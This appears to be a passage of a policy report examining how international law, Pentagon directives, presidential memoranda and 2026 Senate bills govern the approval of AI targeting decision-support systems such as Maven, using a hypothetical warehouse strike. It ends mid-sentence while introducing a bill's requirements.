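# Approval Rules and Prohibitions for Military AI Decision-Support Systems

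## What do military decision-support systems do before a strike?

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information and offers findings or recommendations to a person, who then decides what to do. Armed forces have used such software for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Many newer systems rely on machine learning, and armies now use them to find, rank and recommend targets. Governments and lawyers disagree about how to restrain these systems, and especially about whether rules fixed before a system enters service are enough. The answer depends largely on where in the targeting process the software is used.

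The best-known decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, an American platform that runs on software from the data company Palantir. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described it in Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay" that combines sensor data, satellite imagery and intelligence on enemy troops. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times what it could have managed before. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the software identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The details of its use were still unclear in March 2026, when Chatham House published *The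 Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*.

CSIS also holds that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but the figures it offers cover only speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell matched a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. That comparison shows a large saving in labour but doesn't measure how often the cell was right. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's arrival reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths after the software arrived wouldn't by itself show that the software caused it, but the burden of proof is on those who promise fewer deaths.

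### From an objective to a nomination

Armies normally work through a sequence of phases, called the targeting cycle, between sighting a target and striking it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine on targeting, divides the cycle into six phases, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) follows nearly the same scheme. The phases overlap in practice, and when a target turns up unexpectedly, the staff compress them to fit within the current day's operations.

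A hypothetical case shows when the software is used. During a war, a warehouse stands on the edge of a river town, and enemy rockets are landing on the opposite bank.

In the first phase, a human commander still sets the objectives, such as stopping rocket attacks by first targeting the enemy's ammunition supply. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, judge that meaningful use of AI at this stage is mostly aspirational, though wargaming software may indirectly shape the objectives.

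In the second phase the staff look for the ammunition. A drone films the town for a week and produces far more video than the analysts can watch. An image-detection model scans the footage and draws a box around each truck and crate, which reveals a warehouse where trucks unload at night. (Maven shows these boxes in yellow on the operator's screen.) A second program combines the detection with an intercepted phone call about "the store by the river" and an informant's report from two years ago. Much of the appeal of these systems comes from combining sources in this way. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Maven project, recalled that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

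A third program compares the warehouse with depots that analysts confirmed earlier in the war. It returns a score of 0.87, which puts the building fourth on a list of sixty. Similar techniques are used on people. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that mark someone as a potential target because records of that person's daily behaviour correlate with those of existing suspects. The warehouse's score measures how closely it resembles the confirmed depots. It can't be treated as an 87 per cent chance that the building holds rockets unless someone has checked such scores against what earlier buildings turned out to contain. Nobody has looked inside the crates, and the system's data sources don't include the town's business register, which lists the building as the food store of a farmers' co-operative.

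An analyst accepts the suggestion and nominates the warehouse. The warehouse now has a file, which the American military calls an electronic target folder, and goes through up to two checks. The first is vetting, in which intelligence agencies examine whether the staff have described the target correctly. Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, because vetting every target would overstretch the agencies. Unless the agencies grow too, software that produces more nominations will reduce the share of targets they vet.

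Every planned target must also pass the other check, validation. NATO assigns this to a board under the commander, with operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board considers whether the target serves the objectives, whether an attack would be lawful, and whether the sources are accurate and credible. The staff also consult the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as schools and hospitals. The warehouse isn't on it, but a clinic 200 metres away is. The board validates the warehouse, which puts it on a target list, but nobody has yet approved an attack.

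### From a weapon to a decision

The third phase, which staff call weaponeering, matches weapons to targets. Staff have long used mathematical models for this, with inputs such as the target's size and hardness and the angle at which a bomb will fall. Maven adds an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets within reach, and the operator can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. According to CSIS, analysts also question large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in ordinary language and use them to develop courses of action. For the warehouse, the software's top-ranked option is a large bomb from a jet already in the air, and the second is a smaller bomb from a drone.

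The next step is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm that a strike will do to civilians and civilian objects. Suppose forty people live in the flats beside the target warehouse. The estimate might be twelve civilian deaths for a large bomb at night, when the residents are home, and two for a small bomb at mid-morning. Trained and certified staff normally produce these estimates. Blanchard and Bruun note that some commentators think AI could improve them, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure. Whatever method the staff use, the estimate can be no more accurate than their count of the people in the flats.

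Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, the decision to authorise a strike, or to refer it up the chain of command, may not rest on a mechanical calculation or on casualty estimates alone. If the expected harm exceeds criteria set for the theatre of war, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

The commander therefore begins the fourth phase, the decision, with a ranked list, a recommended weapon and a forecast of two or twelve deaths. Three rules of the law of war apply to this decision.

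**Distinction.** Forces may direct attacks only at military objectives, meaning fighters and objects that serve a military purpose, such as an arms store but not a food store. NATO instructs commanders to presume, when in doubt, that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. The United States recorded a reservation to that instruction in 2021, arguing that a legal presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. Two allies given the same score of 0.87 for a building could therefore differ on whether to presume it is civilian.

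The rule on precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least keep it low. "Feasible" means practically possible with the time and information at hand. If the small bomb at mid-morning would achieve the military aim, the option that would kill twelve people is very hard to defend, wherever the software ranks it. Checking the business register would probably also be feasible.

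**Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if its expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the commander anticipates. The law forbids attacks aimed at civilians but permits incidental harm that isn't excessive. Two expected deaths might be proportionate if the warehouse supplies the rockets now falling on the far bank, and excessive if it holds a few crates of rifles. The rule gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so a strike isn't unlawful merely because it kills more people than forecast.

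Governments can set stricter rules than the law requires. NATO allows its targeting guidance to be tighter than the law but never looser, so the guidance can include fixed limits on civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the United Nations in 2025 that it is the humans using a system, not the system itself, who must comply with the law.

The commander approves a strike with the small bomb for ten o'clock the next morning. In the fifth phase, a crew plans and flies the mission. The crew members must still confirm that the building is the right one and a military objective, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the building isn't. In the sixth phase, analysts assess the damage, again using software, and NATO expects them to track civilian casualties.

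In Maven, much of this work happens on one platform. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that it used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those hand-overs were slow, but each gave somebody a chance to ask about the co-operative.

### When a person only confirms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not be sophisticated, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun identify two differences between autonomous weapons and decision-support software. Autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, while decision-support systems can be used in almost any phase. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will also attack unless something prevents it,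 whereas a false recommendation from a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

Whether a system counts as decision support depends on what its human operator does. Changing a setting can be enough to change the classification. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own.

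Habit and workload can have the same effect with no change of setting. Suppose the commander receives the warehouse along with the other fifty-nine nominations, with half a minute for each and a button marked "confirm". The commander formally chooses the targets but in practice follows the system's ranking. Blanchard and Bruun call a system in this position a de facto autonomous weapon. Their real-world example is Habsora ("the Gospel"), which Israel has reportedly used to recommend targets in Gaza. A person still gives formal authorisation, but the reported workflow puts few obstacles between recommendation and attack, and they warn that such a system could become automated targeting if the controls around it are poor. Nadibaidze and colleagues are similarly wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when in many cases it seems to weaken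 it.

The label also has diplomatic consequences. The UN expert talks in Geneva cover only lethal autonomous weapons, according to a submission by scholars published by the Asser Institute, a law research centre in The Hague. A state that has an officer press the confirm button can therefore treat its system as outside those talks, even if the officer does little else.

### Written rules and learned ones

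Older decision-support software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The no-strike check on the warehouse could compare the building's coordinates with those on a list and raise a warning if they match. Anyone who can read the code can work out what the software will do with a building it has never processed.

The program that scored the warehouse 0.87 works differently. Its programmers wrote a training procedure and supplied images of buildings that analysts had labelled as depots or as something else. The computer then adjusted the model's parameters, a very large number of internal values, until its outputs mostly matched the labels. The code that runs the trained model is generic arithmetic, and much the same code could sort photographs of birds. The parameters determine how the model distinguishes a depot from a barn, and usually no single parameter stands for "arms" or "food". An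 inspector could read every line of the code and still not know whether the score came from the crates, the night-time unloading, or a type of roof common among the training depots.

The main difficulty with a trained model is predicting its output for an input that nobody has tried. Nadibaidze and colleagues contrast rule-based algorithms with trained models partly by consistency, since rule-based algorithms always give the same output for the same input, but a trained model with frozen parameters can be just as consistent. Blanchard and Bruun add that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ from those they were designed for, sometimes with faults that users notice only after significant harm. Whoever has to approve such a system must run it on cases and judge from the results, because reading it isn't enough.

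### Three approvals

Someone has to approve the warehouse strike, but two other approvals should come first. Public debate often fails to distinguish the three.

There are three kinds of approval. The first is for the system itself. A defence ministry or one of its agencies decides that the software is fit to field, perhaps after a legal review, though states have not settled when the law requires one for this kind of software. The second is for using the system for a particular task in a particular campaign. The third is for an individual strike.

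None of these can replace another. Suppose the ministry approved the software used to nominate the warehouse, but only for counting vehicles in drone footage. That approval doesn't cover rating buildings as arms stores, which is a different use with different errors and much worse consequences. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) report that Maven, a real system, began as a tool for analysing video and that operators, by experimenting, later repurposed it for targeting. They call this "intention creep" and argue that such a change should trigger a fresh review.

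They make a similar point about Gaza. They think Habsora and Lavender, another Israeli targeting system, could in principle have passed a formal legal review, and that the failure lay in how the military used them. If they are right, a rule that governs only the first approval would have allowed both systems. A rule at the third approval can stop the strike on the warehouse, but it doesn't fix whatever put a food store fourth on the list, and the commander still has fifty-nine nominations to review.

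## Does international law require a review before such a system is fielded?

Most states are probably required to review such a system before fielding it, at least if the software picks out targets. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

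The United States and Israel, which use the best-known targeting software, never joined the treaty. The treaty also doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method", so lawyers disagree about whether software that only gives advice counts as any of these.

### What the duty involves

The duty to review a system begins long before it enters service. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), a light review is enough while a ministry is studying an idea, but the lawyers must examine it more closely once development begins. A ministry that buys a targeting platform abroad can't rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's review, partly because the ministry may combine the software with weapons that the seller never considered. The reviewers must apply all the international law that binds their state, including human rights law, which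 matters when the software uses intercepted calls and phone records. They don't have to judge whether the software is efficient, ethical or worth its price.

No outside body checks a state's review. Some of the states drafting the treaty wanted an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but few others supported it, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Each state is therefore left to review its own weapons, through a standing committee or even a single official, and the outcome is usually kept secret. Many states seem not to conduct reviews at all. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to do so. A few more may conduct them secretly, but it is very unlikely that another 150 do.

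### States outside the treaty

A treaty rule can also bind states that never joined the treaty if it has become customary law, which happens when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The case that Article 36 has become customary law looks weak. It rests on the treaty's large membership and on an older precedent, a review duty in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Buchan objects that most parties don't appear to carry out reviews, and that the conduct of non-parties should count most. Only two non-parties, the United States and Israel, are known to conduct reviews, and neither accepts that custom obliges it to. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that its means of warfare are lawful, but maintains that the article doesn't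 bind it.

A better argument starts from the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which do bind both countries. Their first article obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war. The Red Cross reads this as requiring a review, and Buchan largely agrees, since a state can hardly ensure respect for the law if it fields a system that soldiers cannot use without breaking it. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 36 because it applies before fielding rather than from the first study, and covers only the law of war. Neither government has to accept this inference, though, and in practice American reviews depend on national directives.

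### Is advice a means of warfare?

The case against reviewing decision-support software is that it does no harm itself. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 US Army regulation limits the term "weapon system" to the weapon and those components that have a direct injuring or damaging effect. On that reading, a program that nominates a warehouse as a target needs no review, although the bomb that hits the warehouse does. A practical objection is that almost everything an army owns, including its maps and radios, has some influence on what it attacks, and its lawyers can't review it all.

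Some states define a weapon system more broadly. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a missile's review must cover a targeting sensor acquired as part of it. Buchan treats Iron Dome, Israel's automated air defence, as one weapon system because an uninterrupted chain runs from detection to interception. Even this broader test excludes the warehouse program, because an analyst, a board and a commander come between its score and the strike.

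The case for review therefore usually rests on the word "means". Buchan adopts a definition of a means of warfare as equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Software that lets staff find sixty targets in the time they once needed to find six changes what the force can attack. Buchan concludes that Habsora and Lavender are means of warfare even though people take the final decisions. Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that reportedly alerts operators when a suspect arrives home, is also a means of warfare. Software that only maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate does not meet the definition.

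The limits of the category are less clear. Buchan quotes a 2017 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) under which any surveillance system that collects and processes information used in targeting would need a review. That standard would cover both the program that scored the warehouse and the one that only drew boxes around the trucks outside.

Such software may also need review as a "method" of warfare, meaning the way a force uses its weapons. Buchan reports that the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska is open to calling it a means, but thinks the important point is that it is at least a method. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* similarly treats systems that influence how weapons are used as methods of warfare, and holds that states must review decision-support software that forms part of the process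 in which they expect to use a weapon. On this view, both the scoring program and the one that ranked the large bomb first would need a review. But "method" usually refers to an established practice, such as high-altitude bombing, and not to the techniques of a particular unit. If one targeting cell had begun using the scoring program on its own initiative, its commander could argue that this was only a technique.

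Goussac and Liivoja prefer not to base the decision to review on labels. In previewing a guide to good practice in legal reviews, which they were preparing with Damian Copeland and three others, they warn that an overly legalistic reading would limit the usefulness of reviews. They favour a functional approach that Copeland had set out earlier. Reviewers list the software's functions, ask whether international law regulates any of them, and check that the armed force could use the software within the rules. Nominating a building for attack engages the rule of distinction, and forecasting deaths in the flats next door engages proportionality, so both programs get a review. This approach is the easiest to apply to the warehouse, but it is only advice, and a ministry that wants to avoid a review can ignore it.

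For parties to the treaty, the case for requiring review is stronger than the case against it. Article 36 lists "means" and "methods" alongside weapons, and those two words would add almost nothing if it covered only things that injure people. The concern that review would extend to maps and radios calls for a sensible cut-off, which each of these approaches has. This reasoning does not apply to the United States, which has never accepted the article's wording.

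### What a review can settle

If the ministry does review the scoring program, its lawyers consider the normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. If that use would always break the law, the state can't field the program. More often they will find it lawful under some conditions, which Buchan wants them to write into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan's example is an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather but badly on rough ground in a storm. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist of when they may deploy it. For the scoring program, the conditions might confine it to the region whose buildings it was trained on and require analysts, before nominating a target, to check civil registers, which would have revealed the food store.

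Reviewers cannot judge proportionality in advance, because it depends on what the commander knows at the time of the attack. The Where's Daddy? system, for example, is designed to find people at home, which creates a clear risk of excessive harm to their families and neighbours. Buchan would have reviewers warn commanders of that risk, require a careful collateral damage estimate, and tell them to consider waiting or using a smaller munition, rather than forbid the system on that ground. Commanders already have most of these duties, so a review of this kind adds little restraint beyond reminding them.

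Learned software also makes it harder to answer the questions a review can address. Buchan warns that even if tests show that the program recognises depots well, its record may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain why. Buchan would require the technical experts to show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, Buchan says the reviewers should impose strict limits or refuse approval. Neither Buchan nor Article 36 sets a numerical threshold for reliability, so two conscientious ministries could test the same program, get the same results and reach opposite conclusions.

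Article 36 makes legality a condition of fielding but sets no maximum error rate or casualty threshold. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a finding that a system is unlawful should override all advice in its favour, but that the ministry can still reject a lawful system on technical, ethical or other grounds.

Reviewers may also have very little time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the British Army's ASGARD, a targeting network meant to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. The army awarded the contract in January 2025 and took a prototype to a NATO exercise in Estonia about four months later. Goussac and Liivoja add that suppliers often hold the performance data a reviewer needs, and that contracts and trade secrets can prevent the government from obtaining it.

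### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the same treaty requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify a target, whether or not anyone has reviewed the software. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) considers it likely that this rule is also customary law, which would extend it to states outside the treaty.

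Most discussion of this duty has concentrated on the person who confirms the machine's suggestion. Wolf argues that it also covers earlier choices:

- which kinds of object count as lawful targets, such as ammunition depots
- whether people alone or people with software will sort the depots from other buildings
- which features the sorting relies on
- the sorting itself, including the human check
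- how the force later identifies and locates the chosen target

A mistake at any of these points can send a bomb into a food store. Wolf argues that the rule couldn't protect civilians if an army could verify carefully at one stage and carelessly at the next. For example, a staff might establish beyond doubt that a factory makes weapons, then order the pilots to fly so high that they can't tell it from the civilian factories nearby. The argument is persuasive about the rule's purpose, but the rule's wording, "those who plan or decide upon an attack", describes a commander better than an engineer who chose the features two years before the war.

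The choice of features matters because targeting software often relies on proxies. The law permits an attack on the warehouse if it stores rockets, not because trucks unload there at night. Night-time unloading is a proxy for storing arms, and food wholesalers do it too. A soldier's uniform is an excellent proxy, but where fighters wear no uniform, software may combine many weak signs. According to reporting in *+972 Magazine*, Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 using signs such as frequent changes of phone. The report's accuracy is disputed, and Wolf uses it only as an illustration.

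Wolf's first precaution is to measure how often the recommendations are wrong. The result affects which further precautions the law requires, because "feasible" allows commanders to weigh the benefit to civilians against the military cost. Suppose two in ten of the buildings that the software recommends are civilian. A list of sixty then contains about twelve of them, and an improvement that halves the error rate spares six. If only one in a hundred is civilian, the same improvement spares roughly one building for every three such lists. A delay of a month to make the improvement might be obligatory in the first case and not in the second. (These figures are shares of the recommended list. The share of all civilian buildings that the software wrongly flags is a different number.)

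The cut-off score involves a similar trade-off. Wolf imagines software that is right 99 per cent of the time about targets that show every feature it looks for, but only half of the real targets show them all. Lowering the cut-off finds more real targets but also flags more civilians. A cut-off of 0.90 would have kept the warehouse from reaching the analyst, along with some genuine depots. Wolf leaves the choice to the commander, who has to quantify both kinds of error first.

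Wolf also distinguishes two ways a human can check the software's suggestion. The checker can look over some of the same data and judge whether the suggestion seems right, or can apply information the software never had. Checking the town's business register is an example of the second. Because this takes only a few minutes, the law would very probably require it under Wolf's reasoning.

If delay counts as a military disadvantage in this weighing, then the faster software makes an army's operations, the greater the disadvantage of every check appears. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a faster method can't use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. This is an interpretation, not settled law. It seems right if the commander simply wants to get through sixty nominations by evening, but it is harder to apply while rockets are landing across the river,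 because the enemy then determines how much time the commander has.

### What states have agreed

Besides these treaty rules, states have issued declarations and resolutions on military AI. Those that cover decision support are not binding, and the only talks that might lead to a new treaty are about autonomous weapons.

| Text or process | Does it reach software that only recommends targets? | Does it bind states? |
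|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (legal review) | Disputed, but probably yes | Its parties |
| Article 57 (precautions) | Yes, through the people who use the software | Its parties, and probably others through custom |
| UN General Assembly resolutions 79/239 (2024) and 80/58 (2025) | Yes, as part of military AI | No |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Yes, as part of military AI | No |
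| Outcome documents of the 2023 and 2024 summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | Yes, as part of military AI | No |
| Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | No, only autonomous weapons | No new rules agreed |

The first of the two General Assembly resolutions affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect views on it. The second led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Goussac and Liivoja point out that the Political Declaration, a US initiative, and the 2024 REAIM summit's Blueprint for Action both mention legal reviews. The United States has thus made a political commitment on such reviews while denying that customary law requires them. Human Rights Watch objects that these initiatives refer to "responsibility" in abstract terms and so risk obscuring what the law already requires.

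The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons reached a decision point in November 2026, at the weapons convention's review conference. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the parties still failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate such an instrument.

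Accounts differ on who was responsible for the UN arms conference's failure to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, emphasizes Russia's role. The conference instead told its group of experts to continue drafting until 2028 and to recommend whether the text should be binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

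Even a treaty from these talks might not have covered the warehouse program. In 2025, Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for decision-support systems: add them to the existing efforts on autonomous weapons, create a separate process, or give them no special treatment. They thought the facts could justify any of the three and the choice would depend on political will. After November, the first option looks unpromising in Geneva, since a forum that can't agree to negotiate on autonomous weapons is unlikely to take on a broader subject. A separate process wouldn't have to work by consensus.

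### Proposals for stricter rules

The Red Cross and the campaign groups all want more than states have agreed, but they would treat the warehouse program quite differently.

The ICRC has called since 2021 for binding rules on autonomous weapons, including a ban on those that target people. For decision support it makes sixteen preliminary recommendations and accepts that well-designed tools may reduce civilian harm, for instance by recognising protective emblems. It says decision-support software should never be part of nuclear command and control, and should never feed target profiles or recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. Otherwise, armed forces should use a system only for tasks and settings in which they have tested and reviewed it, and should never treat its output as the sole basis for a legal assessment. The ICRC also recommends deliberately slowing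 down at certain points to allow time for deliberation. Under these recommendations, the warehouse program could stay in service if it had passed its tests and the analysts compared its score with other sources.

Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as "the basis for targeting decisions". It would last until states had ensured, among other things, that the systems are predictable and explainable, don't use unreliable data, and remain under meaningful human control. The group's main argument is that armies are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them, so the systems end up being tested in combat. Withdrawing a faulty system afterwards doesn't help the people it has already harmed. Whether the moratorium would stop the warehouse program depends on how one reads "the basis". A commander who relied on the score alone would clearly breach it, but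 one who treated the score as a lead to investigate might not.

*AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a paper by the campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty provision, calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until new international rules exist. The halt would apply however carefully staff planned to check the recommendations. The group also wants people to have a right to keep their personal data out of such systems. Some states point to possible benefits for civilians. The group replies that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that hypothetical benefits shouldn't outweigh actual harm. No text that states have adopted includes a halt on AI target recommendations.

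## Which national rules decide whether such a system is fielded?

In the United States, no statute yet sets a standard that software must meet before it may recommend targets. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons contains the strictest approval process, but it largely excludes software that only advises. A 2024 presidential memorandum restricted some advisory uses, but President Trump rescinded it in June 2026. Members of Congress proposed several replacements that year, but none had become law by 8 December 2026. Other governments have mostly published principles and procedures, and Israel and China have published very little.

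### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy

The Pentagon issued Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. Its central requirement is that a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler, who analyses defence policy for Congress, as saying that this doesn't require a person to control each shot. A commander can assess an area, decide to send a weapon there, and leave the weapon to find its own targets.

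An autonomous weapon normally needs senior officials' approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

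At the first approval, the officials check that:

- the design lets people exercise judgement over the use of force
- the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or ask for further instructions
- the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets
- safety and cybersecurity features make failures less likely and less harmful
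- the developers have a plan for testing under realistic conditions
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review

At the second review, officials look for evidence that the finished weapon works as designed, that operators understand its controls, and that the lawyers have completed their final review. None of these criteria sets a numerical limit, so officials can approve a weapon with whatever error rate they consider acceptable for its purpose.

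The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approvals for an "urgent military need". The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver and to state its reasons, the weapon concerned and the waiver's expected duration. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, welcomes the transparency but points out that the act doesn't limit the waivers. Basumallik and colleagues note as a further weakness that the Pentagon needn't send a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

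Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review process is. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the reviews, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The public therefore can't judge whether the directive has ever stopped a weapon.

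The directive's main limitation for decision-support software is that, as Toh notes, its senior approvals apply only to autonomous weapons. If the program that scored the warehouse ran on a drone that bombed any building scoring above 0.90, the drone would need both approvals. The directive requires neither when the program sends the same score to an analyst.

The directive has a middle category, semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It includes weapons with software that points out or ranks possible targets. These weapons must leave room for human judgement, but they don't normally need the senior approvals. A planning platform such as Maven, which staff may use days before anyone chooses a weapon, is harder to fit even into this category. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and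 selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That change would remove much of the gap, though the Pentagon would need to rewrite the directive's questions about completing an "engagement" to suit software that never fires anything.

### The 2024 memorandum

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, applied to AI across the national security agencies, whether or not it was part of a weapon. An accompanying framework divided the riskier uses into prohibited and "high-impact" ones.

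One prohibition applied directly to the warehouse strike. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate collateral damage or casualties before an attack unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained people were overseeing it. Another barred them from removing humans from decisions on nuclear weapons. Although listed as a prohibition, the casualty rule worked as an approval criterion, because a force that tested and supervised its software could use it. The rule also did not cover target nomination, so an agency would not break it if a program mistook a food store for an arms store, as long as the separate program that estimated casualties was tested and supervised.

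High-impact uses, such as identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military action, were allowed with safeguards. Toh lists cost-benefit assessments, evaluation by an independent reviewing authority, training and channels for whistleblowers. Agencies had what Toh calls sweeping discretion to waive these safeguards, for instance where compliance would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. A wartime targeting cell could easily have argued that it qualified for a waiver.

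On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the memorandum and its "associated guidance", which includes the list of prohibited uses. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, controllable and compliant with the law. Agencies must test them and may not use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech. But the memorandum contains no rule on casualty estimates, no category of high-impact uses and no required level of performance. It leaves the detail to later policies, including a classified annex. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little information on how to meet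 the general commitments.

NSPM-11 also required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a new version. An earlier law requires it to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so Congress may learn of a revision before the public does.

### What Congress has already enacted

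One existing statute, section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act, covers advisory software. It orders the Pentagon to set up a team to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, covering performance, testing and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also create a process for reviewing and approving particular uses. That process could provide the task-specific approval that the warehouse program never had when staff moved it from counting vehicles to rating buildings.

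However, the framework isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no performance thresholds and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. A system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year in the department, but the number of users is a poor guide to how much harm a targeting system can do. Maven presumably qualifies, while a scoring tool used by forty analysts in one headquarters wouldn't, even if its output led to more strikes than any other program there.

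### What the 2026 bills would forbid

Democratic senators made five proposals in May and June 2026, after the use of Maven in the Iran war drew attention to the subject. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them and finds broad agreement on three prohibitions: AI should not decide to launch nuclear weapons, the military should not use AI to monitor, profile or target people in the United States, and no system should use lethal force without meaningful human judgement.

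Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act consists almost entirely of these three bans. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill goes further on nuclear weapons and would also forbid using AI to choose their targets. It would ban autonomous weapons in general but allow certain kinds, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks by hitting military objects, not people.

None of these bans would have stopped the strike on the warehouse, because a person approved it, the weapon was conventional and the town was abroad. On decision-support software in general, Just Security likewise concludes that most of the AI likely to affect civilians in war remains outside the prohibitions and depends on the bills' other safeguards. None of the bills contains a default bar on attacks likely to harm civilians or a casualty threshold for strikes that software has recommended.

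### What they would require before fielding

The bills differ more in what they require before the military can use a permitted system.

Gillibrand's is the clearest on targeting software. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would make "target recommendation for lethal operations" a high-consequence application. An official no lower than an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to find in writing that the Pentagon had completed eight steps:

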